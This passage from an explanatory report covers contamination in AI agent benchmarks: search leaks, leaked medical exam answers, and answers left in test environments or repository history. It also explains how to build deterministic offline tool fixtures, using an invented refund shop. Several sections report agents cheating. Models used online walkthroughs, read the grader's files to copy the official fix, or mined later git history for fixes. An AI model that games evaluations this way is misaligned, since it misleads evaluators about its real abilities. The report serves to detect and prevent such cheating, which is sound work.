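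Search greatly improved scores on two of the benchmarks, roughly tripling Sonar Deep Research's score on HLE and more than doubling it on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of that gain. The date cutoff also lowered scores on both, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE, so pages published after the benchmark's release were helping. Some of those pages may have been copies or discussions of the test, and others may have been ordinary new articles. The cutoff relies on dates in Perplexity's index, so a page without a date can get past it.

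GPQA scores hardly changed across the five conditions, even with no search. The models could answer most of these questions without the web, so a few leaked answers made no visible difference to the overall scores.

These results may not apply to other agents. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. However, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents, documents eight cases in which an agent found the official answer on Hugging Face or the preprint site arXiv.

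### Medical exam questions

Medical exam questions are much easier to find online because students share them on flashcard sites, forums and question banks. Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical and biological questions and used a separate detector for each of their three grades of leakage. They looked for pages about the benchmark by searching the web addresses in the results for certain patterns. They looked for the wording of a question by measuring the longest run of text that a page shared with the question. They used another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to detect leaked answers, and it flagged a page only if the page contained the exact question with the correct answer next to it.

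Checked against human judgment, about 95% of the answer detector's flags on MedQA were correct. On 160 questions from the Medbullets set, all of its flags were correct, and it caught 83% of the leaks people had found. No such check was reported for the other two detectors.

| Question set | Questions | Leaked answer found | Accuracy, no sign of a leak | Accuracy, benchmark pages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
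| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 90.2% | 84.4% |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 94.2% | 94.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 74.4% | 80.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 20.8% | 27.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 37.6% | 44.3% |

The last column covers questions where the search results included pages that looked related to the benchmark, but the agent found neither the question's wording nor its answer. In four sets, accuracy on these questions was higher than on questions with no sign of a leak, and in two it was lower, so finding such pages did not reliably help. One reason may be that the detector flags many pages, since its patterns include all of GitHub and any address containing "quiz", "question" or "test". Another may be that the agent searches longer on hard questions, which is the likely explanation on MedQA.

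Leaked answers had a much clearer effect. Wang and colleagues compared the agent's provisional answer just before a leak with its answer on the next turn. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the share of correct answers rose from 19% to 79% after the agent found the official answer. It fell from 28% to 17% after the agent found only pages about the benchmark. These percentages understate the agent's accuracy because a turn without a provisional answer counts as wrong, but that rule applies to both comparisons. A leaked answer sometimes misled the agent for a turn or two because some websites list the answer options in a different order.

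MedMCQA had by far the most leaks, with answers to nearly a quarter of its questions available to the agent. The agent got about 95% of those questions right and 85% of the others. If the two groups are equally hard, the leaks inflated its score by about 2.5 points, which is the share of leaked questions times the gap in accuracy, *c*(*q* − *p*).

Wang and colleagues put the largest inflation at about 4%, on HLE-149, a checked selection of biology and chemistry questions from HLE. This appears to be the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those with no sign of a leak (20.8%). That gap equals six questions, but the agent found leaked answers to only three. Even if it would have missed all three without the leaks, the leaks would explain only 2 points of the gap. The rest is probably due to chance or differences in difficulty, so the 4% figure is weak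 evidence of inflation.

They also gave the first 100 MedQA questions to Google's Gemini Deep Research. On 60 of them, the agent visited a page that contained both the question and its answer. Gemini scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so the leaks could raise its score only slightly.

Restricting the search to reputable sources helps only if the test doesn't come from those sources. Valyu Deep Research, an agent that appears to search mainly curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, encountered no leaks on the same 100 questions. When Wang and colleagues tried it on 100 questions from PubMedQA, a test based on PubMed articles, they found leaks on 65 according to the paper's appendix, or 78 according to its main text.

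### What CAISI found in its own logs

CAISI's review began with tests it had already run for other purposes. According to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three models read each transcript along with the official solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, including examples of what should and shouldn't count. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept cases that averaged at least 5. Human reviewers then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

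The puzzles in Cybench come from past hacking competitions, and participants have published walkthroughs of many of them. CAISI found three runs in which GPT-5 solved a puzzle with the help of a solution it found online, and one in which o3 did the same. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software it was supposed to repair and used the fix it found there.

Hamin and Edelman found these cases in 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs. Both figures are lower bounds because the reviewing models may have missed some cases. They are also averages over many models, most of which never solved a task this way. The two that did, GPT-5 and the older o3, were among the most capable, and GPT-5 succeeded more often. The rates are therefore a weak basis for estimating how often current agents would do the same with open web access.

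Evaluators could not have seen any of this from a pass or fail mark. For this reason, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should always examine the logs. But even after reviewing the logs, evaluators don't know whether the agent would have solved the task without finding the answer.

### Answers left in the test environment

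Some leaks need no internet connection, such as the solution string that CAISI's agents found in a Cybench configuration file.

In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) describe a similar mistake in a test they built, in which agents repair security flaws in open-source software. An early version kept the agent's instructions in the same folder as the grader's files, and the agent could read everything in it. When they recreated this setup with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent's first six tool calls all went to that folder, where a settings file gave the location of the official fix. The agent's patch was identical to that fix. Le and colleagues now keep the grader's files where the agent can't reach them.

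The harness can leak answers too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that one of the agents supplied with τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, had real test examples in its prompt. The evaluators discovered this only after they had finished testing the agent.

Repository history has been the most consequential environment leak so far. To set up a task, benchmark makers copy a project and restore its code to the version just before a bug was fixed. Unless they also delete the record of later changes, the fix remains in the copy. CAISI saw Claude Opus 4 read some later changes on SWE-bench Verified, but did not see it read the official fix for the bug it was working on.

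Newer models have gained much more from such history. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that the public version of SWE-bench Pro still contained the later changes. They made a clean version with identical code and no later history, then ran each model five times on all 731 tasks with the internet switched off. Like the Hugging Face block, the clean version removed the leak without changing the tasks.

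| Model | With later history | Without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | −14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | −6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | −3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.6% | 57.5% | −1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | −0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | +0.5 |

Most of the other models moved by less than a point. Because the gains were so uneven, the leak changed the ranking. Among the 13 closed models that Gupta and colleagues tested both ways, Opus 4.6 dropped from third place to eighth. (Several of the models it fell behind are within a point or two of each other, so the exact place means little.)

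The difference between models seems to come from their working habits. Opus 4.6 opened the official fix and then solved the task in 4.7% of cases, while GPT-5.3 Codex never did. GPT-5.4 did so in 5.3% of cases, more than the 3.3 points it lost on the clean version, presumably because it could have solved some of those tasks without help. These figures count only runs that displayed the exact change with the fix, so they miss agents that found the same code another way. When Gupta and colleagues told some models to consult the history before editing any file, Qwen3.6 27B solved 66.8% of the tasks, compared with 49.7% on the clean version.

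In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found the same leak in SWE-bench Multilingual. The software that prepared the tasks had removed later history only from Python projects. They tested eight models on 300 tasks before and after removing that history, again without outside internet access. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points (24 tasks), Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0, and none of the eight improved. Each model ran only once per version, so the smaller changes could be noise.

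Both results are far larger than the half point or so that the copies on Hugging Face added to HLE scores, even though these agents couldn't search the web. An offline test can therefore be badly contaminated, but the studies tested different agents on different tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that environment leaks are generally worse. Le and colleagues warn that agents can find the same fix through web search or repository history, so blocking only one is not enough. Of the 13 benchmarks and datasets they surveyed, six came with the full later history, and none blocked internet access at the network level.

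### When looking something up is part of the job

Programmers, doctors and security researchers routinely look things up, so it may seem unfair to call an agent's result contaminated when it does the same. Le and colleagues concede this point for repository history, because reading it is a sensible way to investigate a bug and a human developer would do so too.

CAISI's criterion, that an agent should have only the information available in the real setting, helps determine what the agent may use. If a task imitates a programmer fixing a bug in 2019, the agent may use whatever that programmer could have used while the bug was still open.

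Documentation is usually fine by this standard. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* counts manuals and "cheat sheets" for programming languages as legitimate sources in hacking tests, along with an online database of factored numbers. But the documentation must have existed when the original problem was being solved. A programmer working on the Django problem before version 4.1 could not have read the release notes that name the `edit_only` parameter.

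The agent may use a forum answer if the programmer could have found it in 2019. A 2018 explanation of the same error message is allowed, but a 2020 post that quotes the finished fix is not, even if the same search returns both. The date cutoff in Scale AI's study is a rough version of this rule.

A developer working on the bug could not have used the published fix, because it did not exist yet. They would have had the repository history up to that point, which the clean version of SWE-bench Pro still includes. Le and colleagues delete the entire history in their own benchmark, which prevents the leak but also removes information that a real developer would have had.

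CAISI's original instructions for CVE-Bench were too strict. They told agents not to look up any further details about the flaw, which, read literally, ruled out downloading the attacked software's source code. CAISI considered such downloads reasonable because human researchers often make them. The new rule allows them and forbids only looking up further information about the flaw itself, such as a detailed analysis or a ready-made attack.

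An evaluator can apply the criterion only after deciding which setting the test imitates. If a company runs an old version of a program and wants an agent to repair a known bug in it, the agent should find the published fix and adapt it to that version. Writing a fix from scratch might waste the company's time. But if the test is meant to measure whether the agent can fix a new bug, a transcript in which it adapts the published fix would be contaminated.

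PubMedQA raises a similar problem. A doctor asking what the research found would want an agent to find the original article, but finding it defeats the purpose of a test of reasoning from evidence. HLE doesn't imitate any particular job, though the closest match may be a researcher working on a question nobody has answered yet, which has no answer key to find.

Benchmarks often do not specify whether agents should have internet access. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI learned of the difference from the other evaluators' published transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation was unclear about which setting was correct.

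## How a deterministic offline tool environment is built

Evaluators who write every tool themselves control exactly what an agent can look up. They replace the real service with a fixture, a stand-in with fixed data and fixed rules for answering calls. The tools and database in Ana's task are an example.

Three benchmarks from 2024, AppWorld, ToolSandbox and WorkBench, established the basic design. Agents call simulated apps or databases, and graders check how those calls changed the data. The 2026 systems described below follow the same design.

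### Four separate properties

Developers often describe fixtures as deterministic, offline, in-memory and abstract, as if the four words went together. They mean different things:

- A **deterministic** environment always gives the same results for the same starting state and the same sequence of calls.
- An **offline** environment gives the agent's tools no way to reach an outside network.
- An **in-memory** environment keeps its data in the working memory of the program that runs the test, so the data disappears when the program ends.
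- An **abstract** tool is an invented one that keeps the logical structure of a real service and drops its details.

Each property can occur without the other three:

| Environment | Deterministic | Offline | In-memory | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A payment company's test server that sends fixed replies over the internet | Yes | No | No | No |
| Real shop software on a disconnected computer, using the current time and random order numbers | No | Yes | No | No |
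| A cache that keeps live web pages in working memory | No | No | Yes | No |
| An invented refund tool whose replies come from a language model on another company's servers | No | No | No | Yes |

Most fixtures combine several of them. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, turns live web-search tasks into offline ones by crawling the pages in advance, summarizing them with a language model and building a keyword index. The agent's searches never leave the test computer, and a fixed index can return the same pages every time. But the tool isn't abstract, because the content comes from real websites. If a language model on the same computer made up the search results instead, the test would still be offline, but the same search could return different results.

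The word "offline" causes the most confusion. A survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), uses it for tests in which the agent doesn't interact with anything. Its example is Mind2Web, which shows a model saved web pages and compares the model's proposed actions with a person's. The September version of *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording and replaying agent runs, calls its default mode offline "with respect to models". In that mode, the replay takes the model's replies from a log but still sends tool calls to live services. An evaluator who assumed that a replayed run was cut off from the network could send real refunds.

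### The rule for answering calls

A single rule describes how the environment responds to a tool call:

(next state, reply) = *f*(state, call)

The state is all the data that can affect a later reply. Since *f* gives exactly one result for each input, the starting state and the first call determine the first reply and the next state. The next state and the second call then determine the second reply and the state after it, and so on to the end of the run.

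This works only if *f* has no other inputs. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models simulate tools, adds a term to the rule for "runtime inputs" such as the current time. If a tool reads the real time, identical calls can produce different results on different days. The designer can avoid this by fixing the time or storing a simulated clock in the state.

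The designer must also make any randomness repeatable. Programs usually produce random-looking numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. A designer who fixes the seed can include varied prices or occasional failures that are the same in every run.

### Building the shop

#### Starting state and tools

The shop needs three tables, which the test program loads into memory before each run:

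- **Customers:** 17, Ana Ruiz; 18, Ben Cole.
- **Orders:** 1182, customer 17, total $40; 1183, customer 18, total $25.
- **Charges:** 7730, order 1182, $40 at 09:14, paid; 7731, order 1182, $40 at 09:15, paid; 7732, order 1183, $25 at 09:20, paid.

A large benchmark can generate its starting states instead of using handwritten ones. *ComplexMCP* (2026) derives its states from a seed and a configuration. A new seed changes details such as which users exist and what permissions they have, while the structure stays the same.

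The agent's three tools each take a fixed type of argument:

- `find_orders(customer name)` returns a customer's orders and their totals.
- `list_charges(order number)` returns the charges on an order, with their amounts, times and status.
- `refund_charge(charge number)` refunds one charge in full.

The types let the program reject a call such as `refund_charge("the second one")` before it reaches the database. The first two tools only read data. The refund tool returns an error and changes nothing if the charge doesn't exist or has already been refunded. Otherwise it sets the status to "refunded", records the time and returns the amount.

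The clock always shows 10:00 on March 2, 2026. With a real clock, two correct runs would record different refund times, and a grader that compared the whole database with a prepared copy would reject at least one of them. The shop needs no random numbers. If refunds had reference numbers, a counter stored in the state could generate them.

#### A correct run

An agent that handles Ana's complaint well might make these four calls:

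| Call | Reply | Charge 7730 afterwards | Charge 7731 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_orders("Ana Ruiz")` | Order 1182, total $40 | Paid | Paid |
| `list_charges(1182)` | 7730: $40, 09:14, paid; 7731: $40, 09:15, paid | Paid | Paid |
| `refund_charge(7731)` | $40 refunded | Paid | Refunded at 10:00 |
| `list_charges(1182)` | 7730: $40, 09:14, paid; 7731: $40, 09:15, refunded | Paid | Refunded at 10:00 |

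Everything else in the three tables stays as it was.

The grader then makes two fresh copies of the starting state. It marks charge 7730 as refunded at 10:00 in one copy and charge 7731 in the other. It accepts the run if the agent's database is identical to either copy, since Ana gets her $40 back both ways. This run passes, and it would also pass without the last call, which only confirms the refund.

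#### A wrong run

Another agent begins by calling `refund_charge(1182)`, using the order number instead of the charge number. The tool reports that there is no such charge, and the database doesn't change. The agent calls `list_charges(1182)`, which returns both charges. It then calls `refund_charge(7731)`. It also calls `refund_charge(7730)`, perhaps because it interpreted Ana's request as covering the whole order.

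Both charges now have the status "refunded", which matches neither copy, so the run fails. The agent recovered from its first mistake without losing any money, but its last mistake cost the shop $40. Because the environment is deterministic, the testers can repeat these four calls and get the same failure.

#### When the expected result is wrong

Comparing an agent's result with an expected result is reliable only if the expected result is correct. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) audited a benchmark with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In 360 of 945 checkable tasks, the calls stored as correct contradicted the task. One cause was that the task generator drew some random values twice, once for the question and once for the solution.

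Gurram therefore worked out the correct calls from the questions and recomputed the correct tool results. Agents solved 46.8% of the tasks without injected errors by this standard, compared with 27.5% when the stored calls were the standard. A deterministic grader with a wrong answer key makes the same errors every time, so repeating the test won't reveal them.

Checking only the agent's final text can be even more misleading. The benchmark's original check, which looked for words from a short reference text in the agent's answer, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a score of 63.4%. The new grader, which checked the tool calls, their arguments, the resulting state and the values in the answer, gave it 5.6%. The model executed no tools in 94% of its runs. It usually wrote a tool call and a final answer together, and the harness took the answer and ended the run without executing the call.

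### Keeping runs apart

Before the next run, the testers replace the shop database with a fresh copy of its starting state. This works because `refund_charge` finishes changing the database before it replies, whereas many real services accept a request and carry it out later.

*When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) tested how a delayed change from one run can affect the next, using fixed tool calls replayed without a model. In run A, a call told a local service to change a value, and the service did so after 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Run B started with fresh task data, set the same value to the one its task required, and was graded on that value.

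When the two runs shared the service, run A changed run B's result in 150 of 200 pairs, which was every pair with a delay. This never happened when each run had its own storage, or when the testers waited for A's change to finish, restored the value and checked it before starting B. Resetting the data therefore isn't enough if an earlier request is still waiting. The experiment doesn't show how common this problem is, because the delays were built in.

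Connected runs also undermine some common statistics. τ-bench reports the probability that an agent solves a task in all of several independent trials, but the figure doesn't measure this if one trial can affect the next. τ-bench itself avoids delayed changes because, like ToolSandbox, it changes state through ordinary Python functions with no background work. Casheekar and Tangirala also reviewed the public documentation of ten benchmarks. All ten either described at least part of a reset or deliberately kept data between runs, but only three gave full evidence that their runs were separate.

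#### Why the shared calendar is not deterministic

The benchmark that Gurram audited contains both kinds of tool. Its weather tool is stateless, so earlier calls don't affect its reply. It seeds its random number generator with the call's arguments, so a request for the weather in Mumbai always returns the same invented temperature. The tool can therefore answer for any city without a table of cities.

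Gurram later repeated all 10,396 successful stateless calls in the logs, and the simulator reproduced every reply exactly except for the dates in forecasts, which came from the real clock.

The calendar tool fails because concurrent test sessions write to the same calendar. Suppose two agents must each book a meeting at 10:00 if the slot is free. The first to book takes the slot, and the other finds it occupied. The order may be reversed in the next test, even if both agents make the same calls.

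The function *f* still gives the same result for the same state and call. But the state now includes bookings from other sessions, so an agent's starting state and calls no longer determine the replies it gets. A fixed seed would not help because the variation comes from the timing of the sessions, so each session needs its own calendar.

The fault also affects grading. Gurram could recompute the correct reply for a weather task, but for a calendar task the grader had to rely on the reply the agent received during the run.

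### Three benchmarks from 2026

#### ToolMisuseBench

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *ToolMisuseBench*, use deterministic simulators to test how agents cope when tools fail. The benchmark has 6,800 tasks, 1,000 of which form the public test set. They cover database records, document retrieval, files and scheduling. Each task is a structured record that contains:

- the instruction and the starting state;
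- the tools and the arguments they accept;
- the conditions for success;
- a plan of faults;
- limits on steps, tool calls and retries.

The faults include timeouts, request limits, denied permissions, changed argument formats and misleading error messages. A fault can occur on a particular tool, on the *n*th call, for certain arguments or at random with a fixed seed. In the shop, the plan might make the first `refund_charge` call time out for every agent. A changed argument format imitates drift, but the change is the same in every run, so it can't make one agent's test harder than another's.

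The graders check both the final state and the record of calls. Sigdel and Baral also calculate the share of tasks that an agent solves with at most *k* tool calls:

*S*(*k*) = (tasks solved with at most *k* calls) / (all tasks)

This prevents an agent from hiding poor planning behind endless retries.

So far, Sigdel and Baral have reported results only for three scripted programs, not for language models. All three solved 25% of the tasks, whether the limit was 4, 8, 16 or 32 calls. Two of the programs could repair simple errors. They recovered from about half of the timeouts, while the simplest program recovered from none, but they solved hardly any more of the affected tasks. These results show that the test runs as intended, but give little indication of how hard it is for current agents.

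#### BekchiAI

*BekchiAI* (Toruk, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,057 tasks that includes a database much like the shop's. The database has three tables, for customers, products and orders, and runs in memory using SQLite. The grader finds the right answer to a question by running a prepared query on the same database that the agent uses. The answer therefore can't become outdated when the data changes, though it will be wrong if the query is wrong.

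The tasks also specify conventions a real analyst would have to know, for example that amounts are in cents and cancelled orders don't count. The four models that Toruk tested answered between 24% and 87% of the database questions correctly.

BekchiAI combines an invented shop with copies of real web pages, both offline. Its web tools use an index of these pages and return a "not found" error for any other address. In one set of tasks, the agent must find the right page without being given an address. The models scored between 43% and 78% on these tasks, and the model with the worst database score did best.

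#### PDEU-Bench

*PDEU-Bench* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can make plans that fit a user's preferences and revise them as new information comes in. The agents have 94 functions covering 12 areas of everyday life. Some only look up information, while others change the environment's state.

Lai and colleagues built the environment from stored data. They collected replies from real services, such as weather data from Open-Meteo, and had GPT-5.5 generate news items. They then converted everything to a common format and built a search index. GPT-5.5 doesn't generate replies during the test.

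The grading is less predictable than the tools. Many different plans can be good, so there is no single correct final state to compare with. A fixed judge model answers a list of yes-or-no questions about the agent's plans and calls, and a program combines the answers into scores. A different judge could produce different scores even if the tools return identical data. When Gurram tried 17 combinations of judge model and prompt on the same 100 runs, agreement with human graders ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reference texts in that test were poor, which probably made the judging harder.

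### Hand-written, recorded and simulated tools

Testers can write the tool's code, replay replies from an earlier run or have a language model play the part of the tool.

| Method | Consistency | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written code | Replies repeat exactly and reflect earlier changes | Any call the tools accept | People must write and test the code |
| Recorded replies | Replies repeat exactly but may not fit the current state | Only calls in the recording | Cheap to collect and nearly free to replay |
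| Model-simulated tools | Replies can vary, and the model can lose track of changes | Almost any call | Little code, but usually a model call for every tool call |

#### Recorded replies

The simplest recording is a table that lists a reply for each call. Oumi, an open-source AI toolkit, includes such an environment, which returns the stored reply if the arguments match an entry exactly and raises an error otherwise.

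Exact matching is a problem because agents rarely make exactly the same calls twice. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 tasks with ten deterministic tools and ran each task ten times. In a step-by-step comparison of the runs, the average overlap in arguments was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of the differences were harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. Unlike an exact-match table, hand-written code can treat those as the same name.

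A table of calls and replies also can't represent changes of state. In Ana's case, the same call, `list_charges(1182)`, has to return two paid charges before the refund and one afterwards.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) matches each tool's calls to its recorded replies in order. The first call gets the first reply, the second call gets the second, and so on. If the agent makes more or fewer calls to a tool than the recording contains, the replay stops with an error.

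This works as long as the agent repeats the recorded order. Suppose the recording comes from the correct run above, and a new agent lists the charges twice before it refunds anything. The second reply will show charge 7731 as already refunded. The system may not detect the error, because the number of calls to each tool can still match the recording. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that their check misses such changes of order, and that replayed replies may differ from the real tool's when the tool reads hidden data such as a database.

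The October version of *NovaFabric* (2026) can replay recorded results from tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. By default, it ends the replay if a call has no recorded reply or if a recorded reply goes unused. Stopping is safer than inventing a reply, but an agent with a better plan than the recorded one may be unable to finish the test.

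Recordings are better suited to checking whether a change to a program fixes a known failure. Chronicle can replay the events before a faulty refund and then run the new refund code. In tests of this kind on six small recorded incidents, the faulty code always failed and the repaired code always passed. Replaying all six took about 3.5 milliseconds and needed no calls to a language model.

Chawla and Koul also made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools to see how many the tests would catch. The tests caught 51. Another 110 were undetectable by any test built from these recordings, mostly because each recording contains only one input and the alteration did not affect the result for that input. The remaining 31 changed only details that the tests are designed to ignore.

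#### Tools simulated by a language model

A language model that simulates tools can respond to tool calls that nobody anticipated. *OccuBench* (2026) uses a model to simulate the tools for professional tasks. The designers give it a starting state, a description of each tool and rules for the simulation. The program doesn't store the current state separately, so the model has to infer it from the conversation so far.

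Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) supports fixed and simulated replies in the same test. According to ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations*, the program first looks for a prepared reply or error that matches the tool call. If there is none, it can ask a language model to write a reply. The program also keeps a list of records created during the session, so a request for an order that was never created returns an error.

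ADK describes such runs as offline because they don't touch the live service. But Google hosts the default simulator, "gemini-flash-latest", and the name suggests that the model will change over time, which would add a new source of drift.

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) uses simulated tools to train small models. Because a simulator may answer the same call differently each time, it stores the calls and replies for each task and reuses them. This makes the replies consistent but, as with Oumi's table, is a limitation when a repeated call should return something new.

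Simulators make mistakes with state even when they have all the information they need. Liu and colleagues gave seven models the complete current state, the tool's code and a call, and asked for the reply and the resulting changes. They compared the answers with what the code did, using 400 calls from 167 environments. The models got the state right at least 97.5% of the time when a call changed nothing, but they got the whole state right in only 10% to 23% of cases when it changed something. On calls that changed five values, no model got more than 4% right.

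The errors are hard to notice because the reply is often correct. On calls with at least three changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where the state was wrong. In the shop, a model might tell the agent "$40 refunded" but leave the charge as paid. The agent would have no reason to try again, and a grader that checked the database would fail the agent.

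The test is somewhat harsh because it requires every value to match, including times that the model can't know without running the code. The main results also come from models answering without extended reasoning, and newer models may do better. Still, testers have little reason to have a model imitate code that they already have and could run.

#### Using a model to write the code

In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to build the tools before any agent ran. They collected the source code of more than 1,000 MCP servers and had a model rewrite the tools as Python functions that run without the original service. The model also wrote tests for each function. If a function failed, the model could simplify its internal logic but had to keep the same inputs and outputs. The researchers dropped tools that kept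 failing.

The resulting functions are deterministic and run without further model calls. Having a model write them removes much of the work of writing fixtures by hand. Shi and colleagues made theirs to train agents, but evaluators could use the same method. They would need to check the tests themselves, because a model can write the same mistake about how a tool works into both the function and its tests.

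### The model under test still varies

An agent can still behave differently from run to run when its tools are deterministic. In Yagubyan's experiment, each tool always gave the same reply to the same call, so the differences between runs came from the models. The average score was 0.87 on a scale where 1 means that all runs used the same tools in the same order. Fewer than 5% of the final answers matched word for word. The models ran at a temperature of 1.0, a common default that allows considerable randomness in their output.

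Setting the temperature to 0 reduces this randomness but does not remove it. Gurram found that two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 received different verdicts on about 15% of tasks. Some of that disagreement may have come from the shared calendar.

Testers therefore still need several runs per task. An agent that solves Ana's task 80% of the time has only a 41% chance of solving it four times in a row (0.8⁴), even though the shop database behaves identically in every run. But when two runs differ, testers can look for the first call that differs and rule out the tools as the cause. In the runs Yagubyan compared, 60% of these first differences appeared within the first two steps.

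## Does removing the live web reduce contamination?

The shop's database has no connection to the web, its customers are invented, and it gives the same replies to the same calls. The case for using such an environment against contamination runs as follows:

1. Leaked information must reach the agent through some channel.
2. Cutting the network closes the search channel.
3. Invented records have no earlier existence on the web, so general memory cannot supply their values.
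4. Determinism lets evaluators generate matched variants of a task and attribute changes in score to the agent.

Therefore, contamination falls.

The argument works for search-time contamination if the agent has no way to reach the web. It is much weaker for the other two routes because it leaves out whether the tasks are public and where the testers keep the answers.

### Leaked information needs a channel

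This premise is close to true by definition, because an agent can't use information that never reached it. The danger is in leaving a channel off the list. Training data, web search and the test environment are the obvious ones, but *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can also write knowledge of the test directly into the agent's program. For example, an agent for the shop might contain a line that refunds charge 7731 whenever the customer is Ana Ruiz.

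Agent benchmarks often have only a few hundred tasks, so a lookup table of answers could in principle score 100% on many of these benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues consider this a much more serious problem than contaminated training data. Anyone who reads the agent's code would notice a lookup table, but subtler shortcuts are hard to spot. Cutting off the network has no effect on these shortcuts or on training contamination, because both are in place before the test starts.

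Closing a channel also removes only the leaks that have no other way in. Suppose an agent can find the fixes for 6 of 100 coding tasks online, and 4 of those fixes are also in the history of the copied repository. Cutting the network leaves those 4. If the agent solves half of such tasks unaided and all of them once it has the fix, the inflation drops from 3 points to 2. (This assumes that the agent looks in the history when it can't search, which some models do far more than others.)

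### Cutting the network

This premise holds if no tool call can reach an outside machine. Evaluators use several weaker arrangements that sound similar.

Some benchmarks don't need any outside service. SWE-bench Verified is one, but CAISI ran it with internet access, and o3 used that access to look up fixes.

Another approach is to take away the search tool. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for 260 tasks in coding, web development, office work and security. Its agents work in containers, which are closed-off software environments with their own files. If a container has an internet connection, an agent with a command line can still download a page without a search tool. For the web-development tasks, Cai and colleagues also rule out access to the live internet.

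The weakest arrangement is to ask the agent to stay offline. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tests whether coding agents remember facts from earlier sessions. Its prompt tells the agents not to make network calls, but their container has a working connection, and Singh acknowledges that the runs were not isolated from the network. The container needed the connection because the program that calls the model ran inside it, and OpenAI hosts the model, GPT-5.5. Evaluators can avoid needing a connection in the container by running that program outside and sending only the tool calls in.

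### Invented records

Nobody could have written about charge 7731 before the shop's testers invented it, so the premise is correct for newly invented values until the testers publish the task. It doesn't cover how the tools behave, because an invented refund tool can still work exactly like the real ones in the model's training data.

Benchmarks also differ in how much they invent. The 80 coding tasks in WorkBuddy Bench fall into three groups:

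- **Real projects (34 tasks).** The agent gets a snapshot of an open-source project such as Django or Flask, and the reference solution is the change a human actually made.
- **Imitations (24 tasks).** The code is new, but it copies the public interface of an existing library. One task uses a stand-in for FastAPI, a framework for building web services.
- **Synthetic workspaces (22 tasks).** Both the files and the data are made up for the test.

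A model may have memorized the actual fix for tasks in the first group. It can't have memorized the code in the imitations, but its training may have covered the interface well. In the synthetic workspaces, it can use only its general skills.

Cai and colleagues rewrote the requests as short messages from coworkers that leave out the cause of the problem. In one, a product manager asks whether new checkout text is better and adds that purchases made long afterward shouldn't count. An agent that searches for this wording won't find the original discussion. But rewording doesn't remove what a model has already learned about the code, and the researchers acknowledge that models may have seen the original changes.

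Their results don't suggest that such memories helped much. Bug fixes in real projects were among the lowest-scoring coding tasks, averaging 0.47, compared with 0.94 for synthetic data pipelines. But the bug fixes may have been much harder, so some of that 0.47 could still come from memory.

### Determinism

Determinism alone does not prevent contamination, and it makes memorized answers more reliable. If the shop publishes Ana's task, a model can memorize "refund charge 7731", and that answer will work on every run because the database always starts in the same state. With a live payment service, the charge numbers would change and the memorized answer would soon stop working.

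Determinism offers better measurement. Sigdel and Baral argue that without replayable environments it is hard to tell which change to an agent improved its score. That is true, but replaying the same tasks can't show whether a new model improved because it is more skilled or because it was trained on the test. Evaluators need variants of the tasks to distinguish the two.

Suppose an agent solves 95 of the shop's 100 published tasks, but only 80 of 100 variants with the same structure and new names and numbers. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

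√(0.95 × 0.05/100 + 0.80 × 0.20/100) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points. A gap of 15 points is more than three times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The tools follow the same rules in both sets, which rules out drift. The agent probably remembered some of the published tasks, unless the variants are accidentally harder. Evaluators can check for that by giving both sets to a model that finished training before the tasks came out.

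The three properties affect the three routes differently:

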